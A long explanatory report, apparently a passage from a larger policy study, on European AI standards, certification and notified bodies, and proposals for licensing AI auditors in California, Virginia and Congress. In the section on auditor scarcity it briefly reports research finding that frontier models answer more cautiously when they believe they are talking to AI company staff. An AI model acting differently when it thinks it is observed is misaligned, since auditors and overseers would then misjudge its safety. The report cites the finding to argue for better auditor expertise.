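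Some parts of a standard go out of date more slowly than others. Auditors will need to keep test questions secret, draw fair samples and check the grading software whichever model they are examining. A standard could set out these methods and refer to a separate list of tests and limits, which a smaller group would revise every few months. That group would hold much of the power, so it would need to be at least as open as the committee that writes the standard.

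Europe has already traded some participation for speed. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) asked the AI committee to set up a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The wider working groups would then receive the drafts "for information and final comments". This was an understandable response to the missed deadlines, but it gave more influence to people who could already devote a lot of time to the work.

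The Commission could write common specifications instead. In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that it was not planning to, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

### Who sits on the committee?

Nobody outside the committee can reliably say how many of its members work for industry. The Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, sampled the committee's members and found that only 16% came from academia and 9% from civil society. The other 75% could include public officials as well as people from industry.

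The two counts are hard to compare because they use different categories. An independent consultant may have technology companies as clients, and Corporate Europe Observatory wants consultants to disclose whom they represent. Outsiders cannot resolve this by looking up the members, because the committee's online platform shows which national standards body appointed each expert but not who employs them.

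Numbers are also a poor guide to influence. A technology company can pay an engineer to attend every meeting for three years, while a charity may have one person covering AI and several other subjects. The EU helps to fund four organisations that represent consumers, small businesses, workers and the environment in standardisation. Together they receive about €4.2 million a year for their work on all products, not just AI. The Commission reports that they still struggle with the length of the process, the cost of taking part, the way standards bodies are run, and a lack of skills in standardisation.

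Groups representing small businesses, consumers and workers have some influence over the standards, although the national standards bodies hold the final vote. Small Business Standards chairs the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The consumer association ANEC has experts in every working group, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads a task group on inclusiveness.

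CEN and CENELEC accept that they need more small companies, academics and civil society groups. Responding to the EU's single market strategy, they described a lack of awareness and knowledge of standardisation as one of the biggest barriers (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). Training would help with that, but it would not pay for a charity's expert to attend meetings for years.

The Commission defends industry's central role by arguing that companies have the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards. Both points are true, and a committee without developers would probably write tests that nobody could run. But companies also benefit from lenient tests, and the job applicants and bank customers who would benefit from strict ones are much less likely to be on the committee.

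### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory first complained to the European Commission that the AI committee published neither minutes nor a list of participants. The Commission replied in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that transparency is a key principle of standardisation and part of the code of conduct that every participant must respect. Under the same code, however, experts who use information from outside the official minutes must not reveal other participants' identities or employers. Even ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which exists to open up the process, warns that all ongoing projects are confidential.

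In July 2025 the group complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. It wanted the committee to follow rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, which include disclosing members and conflicts of interest. The Commission replied that these rules would exclude experts from companies that make AI systems, because such experts have a conflict of interest by definition. Although this is a good argument for letting those experts take part, it is a weak argument against disclosing their conflicts.

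Anjinho decided the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records that she found no maladministration. In her view, the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and it meaningfully reviews finished standards. She still encouraged it to use the means it has to make the bodies more transparent, and made several suggestions. The headline of the European Ombudsman's press release of 27 November is about the request for more transparency, so someone who read only that could easily think the Commission had lost.

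Some confidentiality is useful because experts may be more willing to change their minds, or to admit that their company's product failed a test, if nobody will quote them. But the committee could keep these discussions confidential and still publish each member's employer and clients, and its reasons for accepting or rejecting the main comments on a draft.

### Who may read the standards?

Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, most of them on the safety of toys. The Commission refused, partly to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies, which sell their texts. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled against the Commission. It reasoned that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that people must have free access to the law,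 so the public interest in disclosure outweighed the commercial interests.

The Commission accepts that it must now disclose such standards, but only after citing them in the Official Journal, because an uncited standard has no legal effect. On this reading, the public gained a right of access to EN 18286 on 14 October 2026 but does not yet have one to the draft on bias. People can comment on a draft during its public consultation, but otherwise they have no right to read a standard until it is much harder to change.

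The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter from April 2026, notes that the court's ruling did not decide whether the public interest also extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The Commission argues that it does not, and that releasing preparatory documents would harm the standards bodies commercially. Minutes and lists of names seem unlikely to reduce sales of the finished text, so the commercial argument is stronger for drafts than for these documents.

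The ruling also did not make standards free in practice. It concerned requests to the Commission, and national bodies such as Germany's DIN still sell EN 18286. The free repositories proposed in October 2026 would be more convenient, but they would take away income that the standards bodies use to fund their work. Someone would have to replace that income, and public money seems appropriate for a text that is part of the law.

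### European, international and American standards

Free access also makes it harder for Europe to share standards with the rest of the world. Many European standards reuse text from ISO and IEC, which sell their standards. Adach lists access to harmonised standards, and its effect on the use of international standards in EU rules, among the problems behind the October proposal. The National Board of Trade Sweden warns that copyright is also unresolved for common specifications, which need to be accessible and compatible with international standards.

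The differences in substance are larger. The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 could not satisfy the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system, finding that the two differ fundamentally in their purpose and in what they mean by "risk". The Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, while ISO/IEC 42001 defines it as the effect of uncertainty, which can include a threat to the company's own plans. Under the second definition, the maker of an unfair hiring tool might judge the risk to itself to be small because rejected applicants rarely sue. Companies using ISO/IEC 42001 are also expected to consider effects on people, but Europe wanted that concern to be central, so it wrote EN 18286 instead.

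The United States has no equivalent of harmonised standards for AI. Its best-known national document, the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is voluntary and sets no pass mark. Compulsory criteria come from particular laws. New York City's law uses a formula for bias, and Illinois's uses frontier developers' own frameworks. Uuk cites a *Financial Times* report that the EU renewed its push for a global agreement on AI after the American midterm elections in November 2026. Even a successful agreement would probably not settle details such as how to calculate an error rate.

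One audit could still gather much of the evidence that several jurisdictions need, because the evidence overlaps more than the rules do. Suppose a company sells the same hiring tool in New York and Germany. An auditor could test it once, on applicants from both places, and examine the company's records once. For New York, the auditor would calculate impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity. For Germany, the company would also need evidence on accuracy, data quality and human oversight. It might struggle to obtain figures on ethnicity there, because EU law restricts the collection of such data. If gathering evidence takes nine weeks and writing each legal conclusion takes one, separate audits for three jurisdictions would take 30 weeks in total, and a shared audit would take 12.

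An audit's conclusions cannot carry over between jurisdictions. The tool in the earlier example has an impact ratio of 0.69. Its users could lawfully publish that result in New York, but a European authority might consider it evidence of unlawful bias. An Illinois auditor's finding that a frontier developer followed its own framework would not establish whether the remaining risk was acceptable to the EU, but the logs and test results behind the finding could be useful in both jurisdictions.

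Governments could make this sharing easier without agreeing on a single standard. They could use common formats for test results and records, and let companies pass an auditor's confidential evidence from one regulator to another. The AI Act already lets assessors from outside the EU work as notified bodies if the EU has an agreement with their country and they meet equivalent requirements. Such an agreement would save a company from hiring a second assessor, but the first would still have to apply European rules to a product sold in Europe.

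## How are certifiers accredited today, and are there enough of them?

An agreement between countries to accept each other's assessors works only if each trusts how the other approves them. By autumn 2026, accreditation bodies in Europe, North America and Australia had accredited organizations to certify AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001. Europe was much less ready to appoint the notified bodies that will examine the AI systems themselves, and people with the skills to staff those bodies are scarce.

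### From application to accreditation

If an Indian firm that already certifies factories' quality management wants to certify AI companies too, it applies to the National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies (NABCB). Like other accreditation bodies, NABCB follows ISO/IEC 17011, which bars it from selling certification itself. The people who assess an application also cannot be the ones who decide on it.

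The firm must meet two standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to certifiers of every kind of management system and covers matters such as impartiality, competent staff and complaints. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for certifiers of AI management systems. NABCB first reviews the firm's documents. The firm lists them in NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026) and fills in its part of a checklist, and NABCB's assessors complete the rest. The form has space for two rounds of replies, so the firm can fill gaps without starting again.

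Outsiders can sometimes comment on a certifier's application for accreditation. The American accreditation body, ANAB, publishes applicants' names and answers every comment that arrives within 30 days of the application. A former client could, for example, report that a certifier had approved it after barely looking at its records.

Documents show what a certifier plans to do, so the assessors also visit the firm's office and watch its auditors work with a client. If the client makes hiring tools, for example, an auditor might ask how it decides whether a new version is fair. A good auditor will not just accept a written policy but will pick a recent release, ask for the test results and find out who approved them. For the assessors to observe this work, the firm needs a client willing to be audited before the firm is accredited.

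After accrediting a certification firm, the accreditation body keeps checking it and can suspend or withdraw the accreditation. The firm also keeps checking its clients, usually with a surveillance audit each year.

According to IAF (2025), Canada's accreditation body used a draft of ISO/IEC 42006 to accredit its first certifier, then began moving that certifier to the published version. This made accredited certificates available sooner, but the published version could have required something the certifier lacked.

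### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

ISO/IEC (2025) published the standard in July 2025. Its strictest rules bar a certifier from advising its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. The certifier also can't carry out their internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". During an audit, it can point out that a client's records of model changes are weak, but it can't recommend a particular fix, because it might then have to judge its own advice a year later.

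Every auditor needs a university-level education or equivalent training, at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI. New auditors also need 24 hours of relevant training and recent experience auditing management systems. These requirements are modest enough that a data-protection specialist who had spent one year on AI could meet them without having trained a model.

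The standard relies on the team to make up for such gaps. Together, its members must understand machine learning, data quality, bias and the client's kind of AI, so a certifier with a good team for fraud detection may need different people for computer vision. They must also be able to trace signs of serious harm back to the part of the management system that failed. If a hiring tool has been rejecting disabled applicants, for example, the team should find out whether the company never tested for this or tested and ignored the result.

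The team leader must have taken part in at least three audits to ISO/IEC 42001 under an auditor who had already conducted three. Almost nobody could have met this rule at first, so until the end of 2027 three audits to ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard, count instead. Some early certificates may therefore come from teams whose leader had never audited the management of AI. After 2027, a new certifier without an experienced leader will have to hire one or have its staff train under one, which could give established firms an advantage.

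Certifiers compete on price, so a client can save money by choosing one that quotes four days over one that quotes ten, even though the shorter audit is likely to find less. ISO/IEC 42006 has a compulsory annex on calculating audit time and another with worked examples. The staff who set the time must know the basics of AI and the client's industry. A certifier may visit beforehand to settle the scope and check that the client is ready, but it may not use preparatory work to shorten the audit.

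Before the audit, the certifier must ask whether the client intends to withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the auditors cannot do their job without it, the audit cannot go ahead until the certifier and client agree on access. This is stricter than OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce, in which the assessment continues and Transluce reports what OpenAI refused to provide. But the client pays the certifier that decides whether the audit can go ahead, and an accreditation body may see only a sample of such decisions.

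### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

ISO and IEC write the standard but do not award certificates. Private certifiers do the audits, as CEPA explains. They certify that a company's system for managing AI, within a stated scope, meets the standard, but not that any model is safe or accurate. Under ISO/IEC 42006, each certificate must state that it does not authorise the company to label its products.

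AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, announced an accredited certificate in November 2024 that covered four services, including Amazon Textract, which reads text from scanned documents. A year later, AWS passed its first surveillance audit "with no findings", meaning that the auditors found no failure to meet the standard in how AWS manages the services. This result does not show that Textract reads text accurately, so a hospital that wants to know how often it misreads handwritten prescriptions still has to test it.

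The certificate must also identify the company's "statement of applicability", which lists the controls the company uses and explains why it left others out. Customers should ask for this document, because two companies with the same certificate may have chosen different controls. The certificate's date also matters. AWS got its certificate eight months before ISO/IEC 42006 came out, so the auditors did not have to meet its final requirements.

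ISO/IEC 42006 allows a product certifier to use a management certificate as evidence instead of repeating the same checks, but the certifier would still have to examine the product.

### Products, laboratories and people

An accredited organisation is competent only in the work its accreditation covers. The table shows what different kinds of assessor could conclude about a company that makes face-recognition software.

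| Standard for the assessor | What the assessor does | Possible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifies management systems | The company manages its AI as ISO/IEC 42001 requires |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifies products, services and processes | The software meets a product standard |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Tests products or calibrates instruments | The software missed 2% of matches in a specified test |
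| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspects | The cameras and software at one railway station meet the stated requirements |
| ISO/IEC 17024 | Certifies people | An employee is competent to audit AI management systems |

Jacobs and colleagues stress that accreditation to ISO/IEC 17021-1 alone does not make an organisation competent to assess technical systems. The association of European accreditation bodies recommends ISO/IEC 17065 for the AI Act's notified-body procedure, because the assessor has to examine the system's technical documentation as well as the company's management. The recommendation is not binding, but neither the EU nor its member states had chosen a different standard. A certifier with an excellent record on ISO/IEC 42001 may therefore need a second accreditation and different staff before it can assess face-recognition software under the act.

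Certificates for individual auditors are newer. On 18 August 2026, UKAS accredited its first issuer, PECB (2026), a training and certification company, to certify people who set up or audit AI management systems. ANAB has given TRECCERT a similar accreditation. These certificates could help employers choose between applicants, but they do not allow an individual to certify a company.

### How many certifiers and certificates are there?

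Few certifiers are accredited so far, but the number is growing. BSI, Britain's national standards body, which also sells certification, was the first certifier UKAS accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 (ITWeb, *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA*, 2025). It already had accreditation from the Dutch body, RvA. ANAB accredited the German certifier DQS in February 2026 (DQS, 2026) and BSI in March (BSI, 2026). By July, Bureau Veritas had announced its accreditation from Italy's Accredia (Bureau Veritas, *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*, 2026). The joint accreditation body of Australia and New Zealand had accredited four certifiers by September (Lagonsin, *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation*, 2026).

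Adding up the accreditation bodies' lists would overcount certifiers, since BSI alone would be counted three times. The total would also be a poor measure of capacity, because one certifier might have two qualified auditors and another fifty.

The number of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates is harder to establish. ISO's yearly survey is the usual source for such figures, but GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) covers 16 standards, and ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of them. The survey lists 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, which suggests how many information-security auditors could move into AI. Many of them already know how to audit a management system, and ISO/IEC 42006 recognises that experience, so the supply of ISO/IEC 42001 auditors could grow fairly quickly if companies want more certificates.

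Accredited certifiers also have to compete with cheaper, unaccredited services. BSI (2025) warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers and noted that AI developers offer many of Britain's AI assurance services. BSI has a commercial interest in this warning, since it sells both ISO/IEC 42006 and accredited certification. But a customer can easily check whether the warning applies to a certificate by asking which accreditation body, if any, accredited its issuer.

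### How a notified body gets its designation

A certifier can work without accreditation if customers accept its certificates, but a notified body must be designated because the EU AI Act gives its certificates legal force. A laboratory that wants to assess the biometric systems and products for which the act requires an outside assessor applies to the national authority responsible for notified bodies. Its application describes the assessments it wants to carry out and the kinds of AI it understands, and includes an accreditation certificate, the preferred evidence of competence, if it has one.

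The European Commission's *Article 31* requires the laboratory to be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Neither the laboratory nor its senior managers or assessors may take part in designing, selling or using high-risk AI systems, though they may use systems they need for their own operations. They also may not do consultancy work that could compromise their judgement. The laboratory needs liability insurance unless the state accepts liability.

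The certifier must also have permanent access to enough technical, legal, scientific and administrative staff who know the relevant kinds of AI. It can outsource some of the work, but its own staff must be able to judge whether that work was done well. By contrast, ISO/IEC 42006 bans outsourcing for ISO/IEC 42001 certification, although certifiers may use individual outside auditors and experts.

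If the laboratory qualifies, the national authority notifies the Commission and the other member states. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 30 Notification Procedure*, the notification includes the types of AI the laboratory may assess and the evidence of its competence. The Commission and the other member states then have two weeks to object if the laboratory is accredited, or two months if it relies on other evidence. The laboratory can start work if nobody objects.

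The notification has to use the codes that the Digital Omnibus introduced. To assess software for recognising faces in camera footage, a laboratory would need one code for remote biometric identification and another for systems that process images and video. Emotion recognition from voices would need two different codes. Another code covers emerging technologies, including AI agents, though it is hard to see how a laboratory could prove competence in such new technology.

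The national authority must investigate if it has good reason to think that a notified body no longer meets the requirements. After hearing the body's side, the authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation. The Commission can also investigate, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 37 Challenge to the Competence of Notified Bodies*. This matters if a government is reluctant to act against a national champion.

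When a notified body loses its designation, the certificates it properly issued stay valid for nine months, provided that a national authority confirms that the systems pose no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for them. If only one or two bodies cover that kind of AI, there may be no other body to take over. Authorities could then hesitate to remove a bad body because honest companies would lose their certificates.

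### What the 2026 changes do for capacity

The European Union used the Digital Omnibus to try to speed up designation. An organisation that wants to assess both medical devices and the AI in them can submit one application and go through one assessment, if the medical-device law provides for this. Existing notified bodies can reuse documents from their earlier designations. An organisation designated under several product laws only has to apply once under the AI Act, and the authority that already supervises it will normally handle the combined application.

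Existing notified bodies may temporarily assess AI in products, but only if an authority has already checked their independence, competence and permanent staff against the AI Act's requirements. According to the regulation's introduction, this permission lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would end it about six months before the rules for AI in products take effect. The binding text sets only a January 2028 deadline for these bodies to submit their applications. A body that applied on time could argue that it may continue while it waits for an answer, but the Commission should settle this before manufacturers book assessments.

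These changes do not help if a country has no authority to process applications. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some member states were late in appointing one. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, expected designation procedures to start only in early 2027. It wrote this before the Digital Omnibus became law. Its members benefit from simpler rules, but they also know how long designation takes.

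In March 2026 the Dutch accreditation body accredited DEKRA, a German certification company, to assess high-risk biometric systems under the AI Act, which BriefGlance's *EU's AI Watchdog* (2026) describes as a first. The accreditation is strong evidence in an application to become a notified body, but it does not make DEKRA one. Published accounts do not make clear how many organisations had completed both accreditation and notification by December 2026. Providers should check the Commission's official list of notified bodies rather than rely on press releases about accreditation.

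### The medical-device precedent

Europe has had a shortage of notified bodies before. Stricter rules for medical devices began to apply in May 2021, and existing notified bodies had to obtain a new designation under them. Too few did so in time to handle the devices that needed new certificates. Certification often took more than a year, and in 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for older devices, in some cases to the end of 2028.

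If 300 medical products with AI needed certificates by August 2028 and ten notified bodies could each assess 15 a year, assessing them all would take two years. If the bodies started in January 2027, the last manufacturer would get its certificate about five months late. If designating the bodies took until January 2028, the last certificate would be 17 months late.

A lack of harmonised standards could cause just as much delay. Team-NB warns that assessments will be more complex without them, because the assessor and the manufacturer have to work out suitable tests for each product. If this reduced each body's output from 15 assessments a year to 10, the last manufacturer would again be 17 months late, even if assessments started in January 2027. Finishing the standards on accuracy and data would shorten the queue, as would adding more notified bodies.

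The comparison with medical devices has limits. The exemption for AI products already on the market will spare notified bodies from assessing many of them, and hiring and credit tools will add little to the queue because their makers assess them themselves. The shortage is therefore likely to hurt makers of new medical products most, along with biometric companies that lack a complete set of standards. The biometric companies also face a deadline eight months earlier than the one for medical products.

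Politicians may respond to a queue by postponing the rules again, as they did for medical devices. They could also allow faster, more superficial checks. A better response would be to prioritize the products that could do the most harm and publish the average waiting time for each code, so that certifiers could see where to expand and manufacturers where to apply.

### Why auditors with AI expertise are scarce

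An audit team needs more than one kind of expert. An auditor who understands model training may know little about protecting model weights from theft, and neither skill helps much with judging a clinical trial. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors need a counterpart for every kind of developer, because otherwise nobody can check that developer's work. This may overstate the need, since one experienced engineer can often examine the work of several specialists.

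Finding qualified auditors is much harder for frontier models than for ordinary products. An audit of a small credit vendor might need a statistician, a software engineer and someone who knows lending law. An audit of a frontier developer could need specialists in reinforcement learning, cybersecurity, biology and interpretability, among others. Developers want to hire many of the same people, and can offer them more computing power and the chance to build something new instead of checking someone else's work.

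The independence rules further limit who can audit a company. An engineer who owns shares in it has a conflict of interest, and one who recently worked there may have to assess their own code. Someone from a rival developer might know what to look for, but the company would have good reason to keep them away from its secrets. An auditor who spends years away from development avoids these conflicts, but their knowledge of how companies build models gradually goes out of date.

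That loss matters because testing methods change quickly. Krywko describes research published by Transluce in August 2026, which found that frontier models tend to answer more cautiously when they believe they are talking to an AI company's staff. The effect was small on average, but an auditor who did not know about it might test a model through a company account and think it safer than it is. The training ISO/IEC 42006 requires would probably not cover a finding this recent. Notified bodies and certifiers will have to give their experts paid time for research, even though no client pays directly for it.

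Sharing experts would help. A notified body could bring in a university's speech-recognition specialist for two weeks instead of competing to hire one permanently, provided the specialist had no stake in the product. It would still need someone on its own staff who could tell whether the specialist had run the right tests. If it employs nobody with that knowledge, the national authority should not designate it to assess that kind of AI, even if this makes the queue longer.

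## How could a licence for AI auditors work?

Accreditation under the ISO standards shows that a certifier can examine how a company manages its AI. It does not show whether the certifier is fit to examine a frontier model or a hiring tool, and in most places anyone can still offer to do so. California passed two laws in September 2026 that begin to change this. One lets the state designate auditors it considers expert, and the other will require many auditors to register, but most of the difficult work of telling good auditors from bad ones remains to be done.

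### California's designation and register

*Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed both laws in the same week. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organisations" (IVOs). The law's full text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) defines an IVO as an AI auditor that the agency has designated as having demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks.

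An applicant must submit its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it plans to use. The agency has to consider at least whether the applicant can assess risks, whether its staff have enough technical expertise, how it manages conflicts of interest, and whether it is independent of the companies it assesses. The law doesn't define how much expertise is enough. An IVO can charge companies market rates for assessments, but its fee can't depend on the result.

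The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. It must consider failures to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor records, lapses in cybersecurity, and any conduct that casts reasonable doubt on an IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. Starting a year after its designation, each IVO must report annually on its methods and on any changes to its funding and governance. It does not have to submit finished audits, so the agency might not know how well the IVO does its work.

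AB 1405 is stricter about who may work as an auditor. According to the official summary reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must set up a public register by 1 January 2029. From that date, an unregistered person may not offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit". SB 813 defines this as an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the same definition, a researcher who tests a chatbot's medical advice out of curiosity will not need to register.

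Registered auditors must show their registration number in advertisements and give each client a signed statement that the audit followed the law. They may not negotiate for a job with a client during the audit. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate. A violation is grounds for removal from the register and referral to the attorney general.

Registration is weak evidence of skill. Under an earlier version of the bill, described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), auditors would have listed any relevant certifications and described their procedures in enough detail for an outsider to judge them. If the final register works the same way, an auditor with no certifications could still advertise a state registration number, which customers might mistake for a mark of approval.

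Licensed accountants must register too, but AB 1405 exempts them from some of its rules on reporting and independence if they meet certain conditions. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which must investigate and report back. The exemption avoids duplication, since accountants already have professional rules on independence. But the board's expertise is in accounting, so it may struggle to judge whether an accountant tested a neural network properly.

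SB 813 explicitly does not require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo a covered audit to develop, deploy or operate AI in California. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (July 2026) notes that the state had not yet enacted any requirement for independent AI audits, despite numerous attempts. Earlier versions of the frontier-model law SB 53 and a law on companion chatbots both included such a requirement, but it was removed before they passed.

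The committee concluded from industry's objections that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit and to what standard. The new laws could therefore make it easier to pass legislation requiring audits. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". California's designation could also be useful in Illinois, where frontier developers will need an auditor with "demonstrated competence" from 2028.

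### How SB 813 shrank

SB 813, a 2025 bill, would have offered developers protection from lawsuits. The attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI systems, and courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified system was not liable for harm the system caused. A victim would have had to rebut that presumption to win. Brundage and colleagues warn that a broad liability shield in return for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off.

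By June 2026, the bill had replaced the liability protection with a state commission. Its seven members would have published one kind of standard for meeting the law and another for systems that substantially exceeded it. IVOs would have specialised in the second. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, liked this design because a standing commission could update its standards as the technology changed. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. Working groups of specialists could have dealt with much of this objection, and the bill already provided for some.

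According to the Business Software Alliance, amendments on 24 August removed both the commission and the state's duty to write standards. Six days later, the senate approved the final version by 37 votes to 0.

The final law still refers to standards. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed "a standard identified under this chapter" is relevant but not conclusive. For example, if a patient sues the maker of a diagnostic tool, the maker can cite its audit as evidence of care, and the patient can reply that the audit never tested the tool on people like her.

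The Business Software Alliance points out that the law does not explain who identifies a standard, or how a court should decide whether it applies to the case. The commission would have published a list of standards. The agency's working groups will instead advise on identifying them, and the agency would avoid a lot of litigation by publishing a list itself. The alliance also asked for a sentence saying that the lack of an audit cannot by itself establish negligence. The law does not include one, though it does rule out liability based solely on failure to follow a standard.

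### Virginia and Congress

Virginia's HB 797 shrank even more. Under the original bill, summarised in VPAP's *Virginia Information Technologies Agency; artificial intelligence; independent verification organizations* (2026), the state's technology agency would have licensed IVOs with help from an expert advisory board. The version that passed, printed in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), only directs a legislative commission to study whether such a framework is feasible and report by 1 November 2026. If the commission favours a framework, it must also consider whether a licence would work and which agency could run it.

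Fathom (2026), the non-profit that sponsored SB 813, reports that the bill passed by 84 votes to 14 in one chamber and 40 to 0 in the other. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* suggests that legislators could consider a licensing bill in early 2027. The study covers standards for preventing personal injury and property damage, so a licence based on it might not cover auditors who check hiring tools for discrimination.

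The most complete American licence so far is only a draft. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published the Great American AI Act, which would have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation license IVOs. Large frontier developers would have to hire a licensed IVO to check their compliance and the adequacy of their safety measures. The center would review the audit results and could suspend or revoke a licence. California's agency can also suspend or revoke its designations, but it will not routinely see the audits.

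### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a licence with several grades. The first grade would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Auditors could then earn endorsements in specialisms such as information security, biosecurity or alignment. An organisation would qualify through its credentialed staff and its quality management. People without a credential could do limited technical work on an audit, which would let newcomers gain experience. Brundage and colleagues suggest training graduate students and other academics, many of whom already have the technical skills and could use the extra income.

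A separate non-profit body, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), would oversee the auditors. The United States created the PCAOB after the accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. The new body would write standards for auditors and inspect their work, and it could fine them or revoke their accreditation. A government would give final approval to the standards, which would give the body public authority. But the body could pay more than a government agency, so it could hire people who might otherwise join a developer.

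A body with this much power could fall under the influence of the companies or governments it deals with. Brundage and colleagues want its board to include many people from outside the AI and auditing industries. They also suggest letting several governments appoint and remove members. That might make its licences credible in more countries, but governments that disagree about AI could block one another's candidates.

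They expect creating such a body to take time because it needs legislation. Until then, they want philanthropists, insurers, investors and AI companies to pay for public ratings of auditors. One useful measure would be how often two auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. If they often disagree, a company can get a better result by changing auditor, even if both auditors are honest.

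### Private regulators in competition

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) propose that governments require AI companies to buy regulatory services from a private regulator of their choice. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?* explains that governments would license and oversee these regulators, which would monitor the companies.

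Legislators often lack the knowledge to turn a public goal into technical rules. But if they leave the rules to industry, private companies make choices that should belong to the public. The proposed regulatory market is meant to solve both problems. The government would choose the goal, and private regulators would compete to find the best way of reaching it. For example, the government might limit how often a hiring tool wrongly rejects qualified disabled applicants. One regulator might test every new version before release, while another might check real decisions each month.

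Competition could also reward leniency, since a company will be tempted to choose the regulator that asks the least of it. The government can prevent this only if it can tell which regulators get good results. It could do so for hiring tools, which make thousands of decisions a year, but it would find this much harder for catastrophes. Suppose the companies under a lax regulator together have a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, and those under a strict one have a 0.1% chance. After five years, the lax regulator has a 95% chance of a clean record (0.99^5), and the strict one has a 99.5% chance. The government would probably see no difference between them, although one allows ten times the risk.

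AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money. But insurers have the same difficulty with rare disasters, since they can collect premiums for years before discovering that they charged too little.

Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, and Hadfield listed an affiliation with OpenAI on the 2023 version of the paper. Both companies would be customers in the proposed market. That is a reason to look closely at the proposal's safeguards, though it does not make the argument wrong.

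### Disclosure rules and personal certificates

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, requires less of evaluators. According to Brundage and colleagues, it covers disclosure of who carried out an evaluation, what they examined, what access they lacked and what they could not publish. A reader would learn, for example, if a company had limited the evaluators to seven questions. Evaluators can adopt such a standard without waiting for a law. But it does not test their competence, so an incompetent evaluator could still make every disclosure honestly.

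Some bodies, such as PECB and TRECCERT, test and certify individual auditors of AI management systems. These personal certificates move with the holder from job to job, which helps small firms show that their staff are qualified. But a frontier audit needs a team, and one member's certificate does not show that the others are competent. A manager can also soften a certified auditor's findings before the report goes out. Personal certificates would matter more if the law required the lead auditor who signs the report to hold one, because that person would then risk their career by signing a bad report.

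The designs differ most in what happens after an auditor has qualified.

| Design | Who tests competence? | Who inspects finished audits? | Sanctions | Who is liable for a bad audit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's two laws | The state agency, for IVOs | Nobody routinely; the agency can investigate alleged violations | Loss of designation or registration; referral to the attorney general | No special rule in SB 813, so the general law applies |
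| Accreditation with an auditor of auditors | An accreditation programme | The oversight body | Fines; loss of accreditation; referral for enforcement | The auditor, with limited protection for good-faith work |
| Regulatory markets | The government, when it grants a licence | The government, as part of its oversight | Loss of licence | The legislation would have to settle this |
| AEF-1 | Nobody | Outside watchdogs can check the disclosures | Bad publicity | The general law applies |
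| Personal certificates | The body that issues the certificate | Usually nobody | Loss of the certificate | Usually the auditor's firm, under its contract |

Some of these designs would work well together. A licence could require an audit firm to make the disclosures in AEF-1 and its lead auditors to hold personal certificates. The auditor of auditors would fill the largest gap in California's laws by reviewing completed audits.

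### An exam with planted faults

A licensing body could test auditors' competence by giving them a system with known faults and counting how many they find. Laboratories already take similar tests, in which an organiser sends them samples whose contents it knows.

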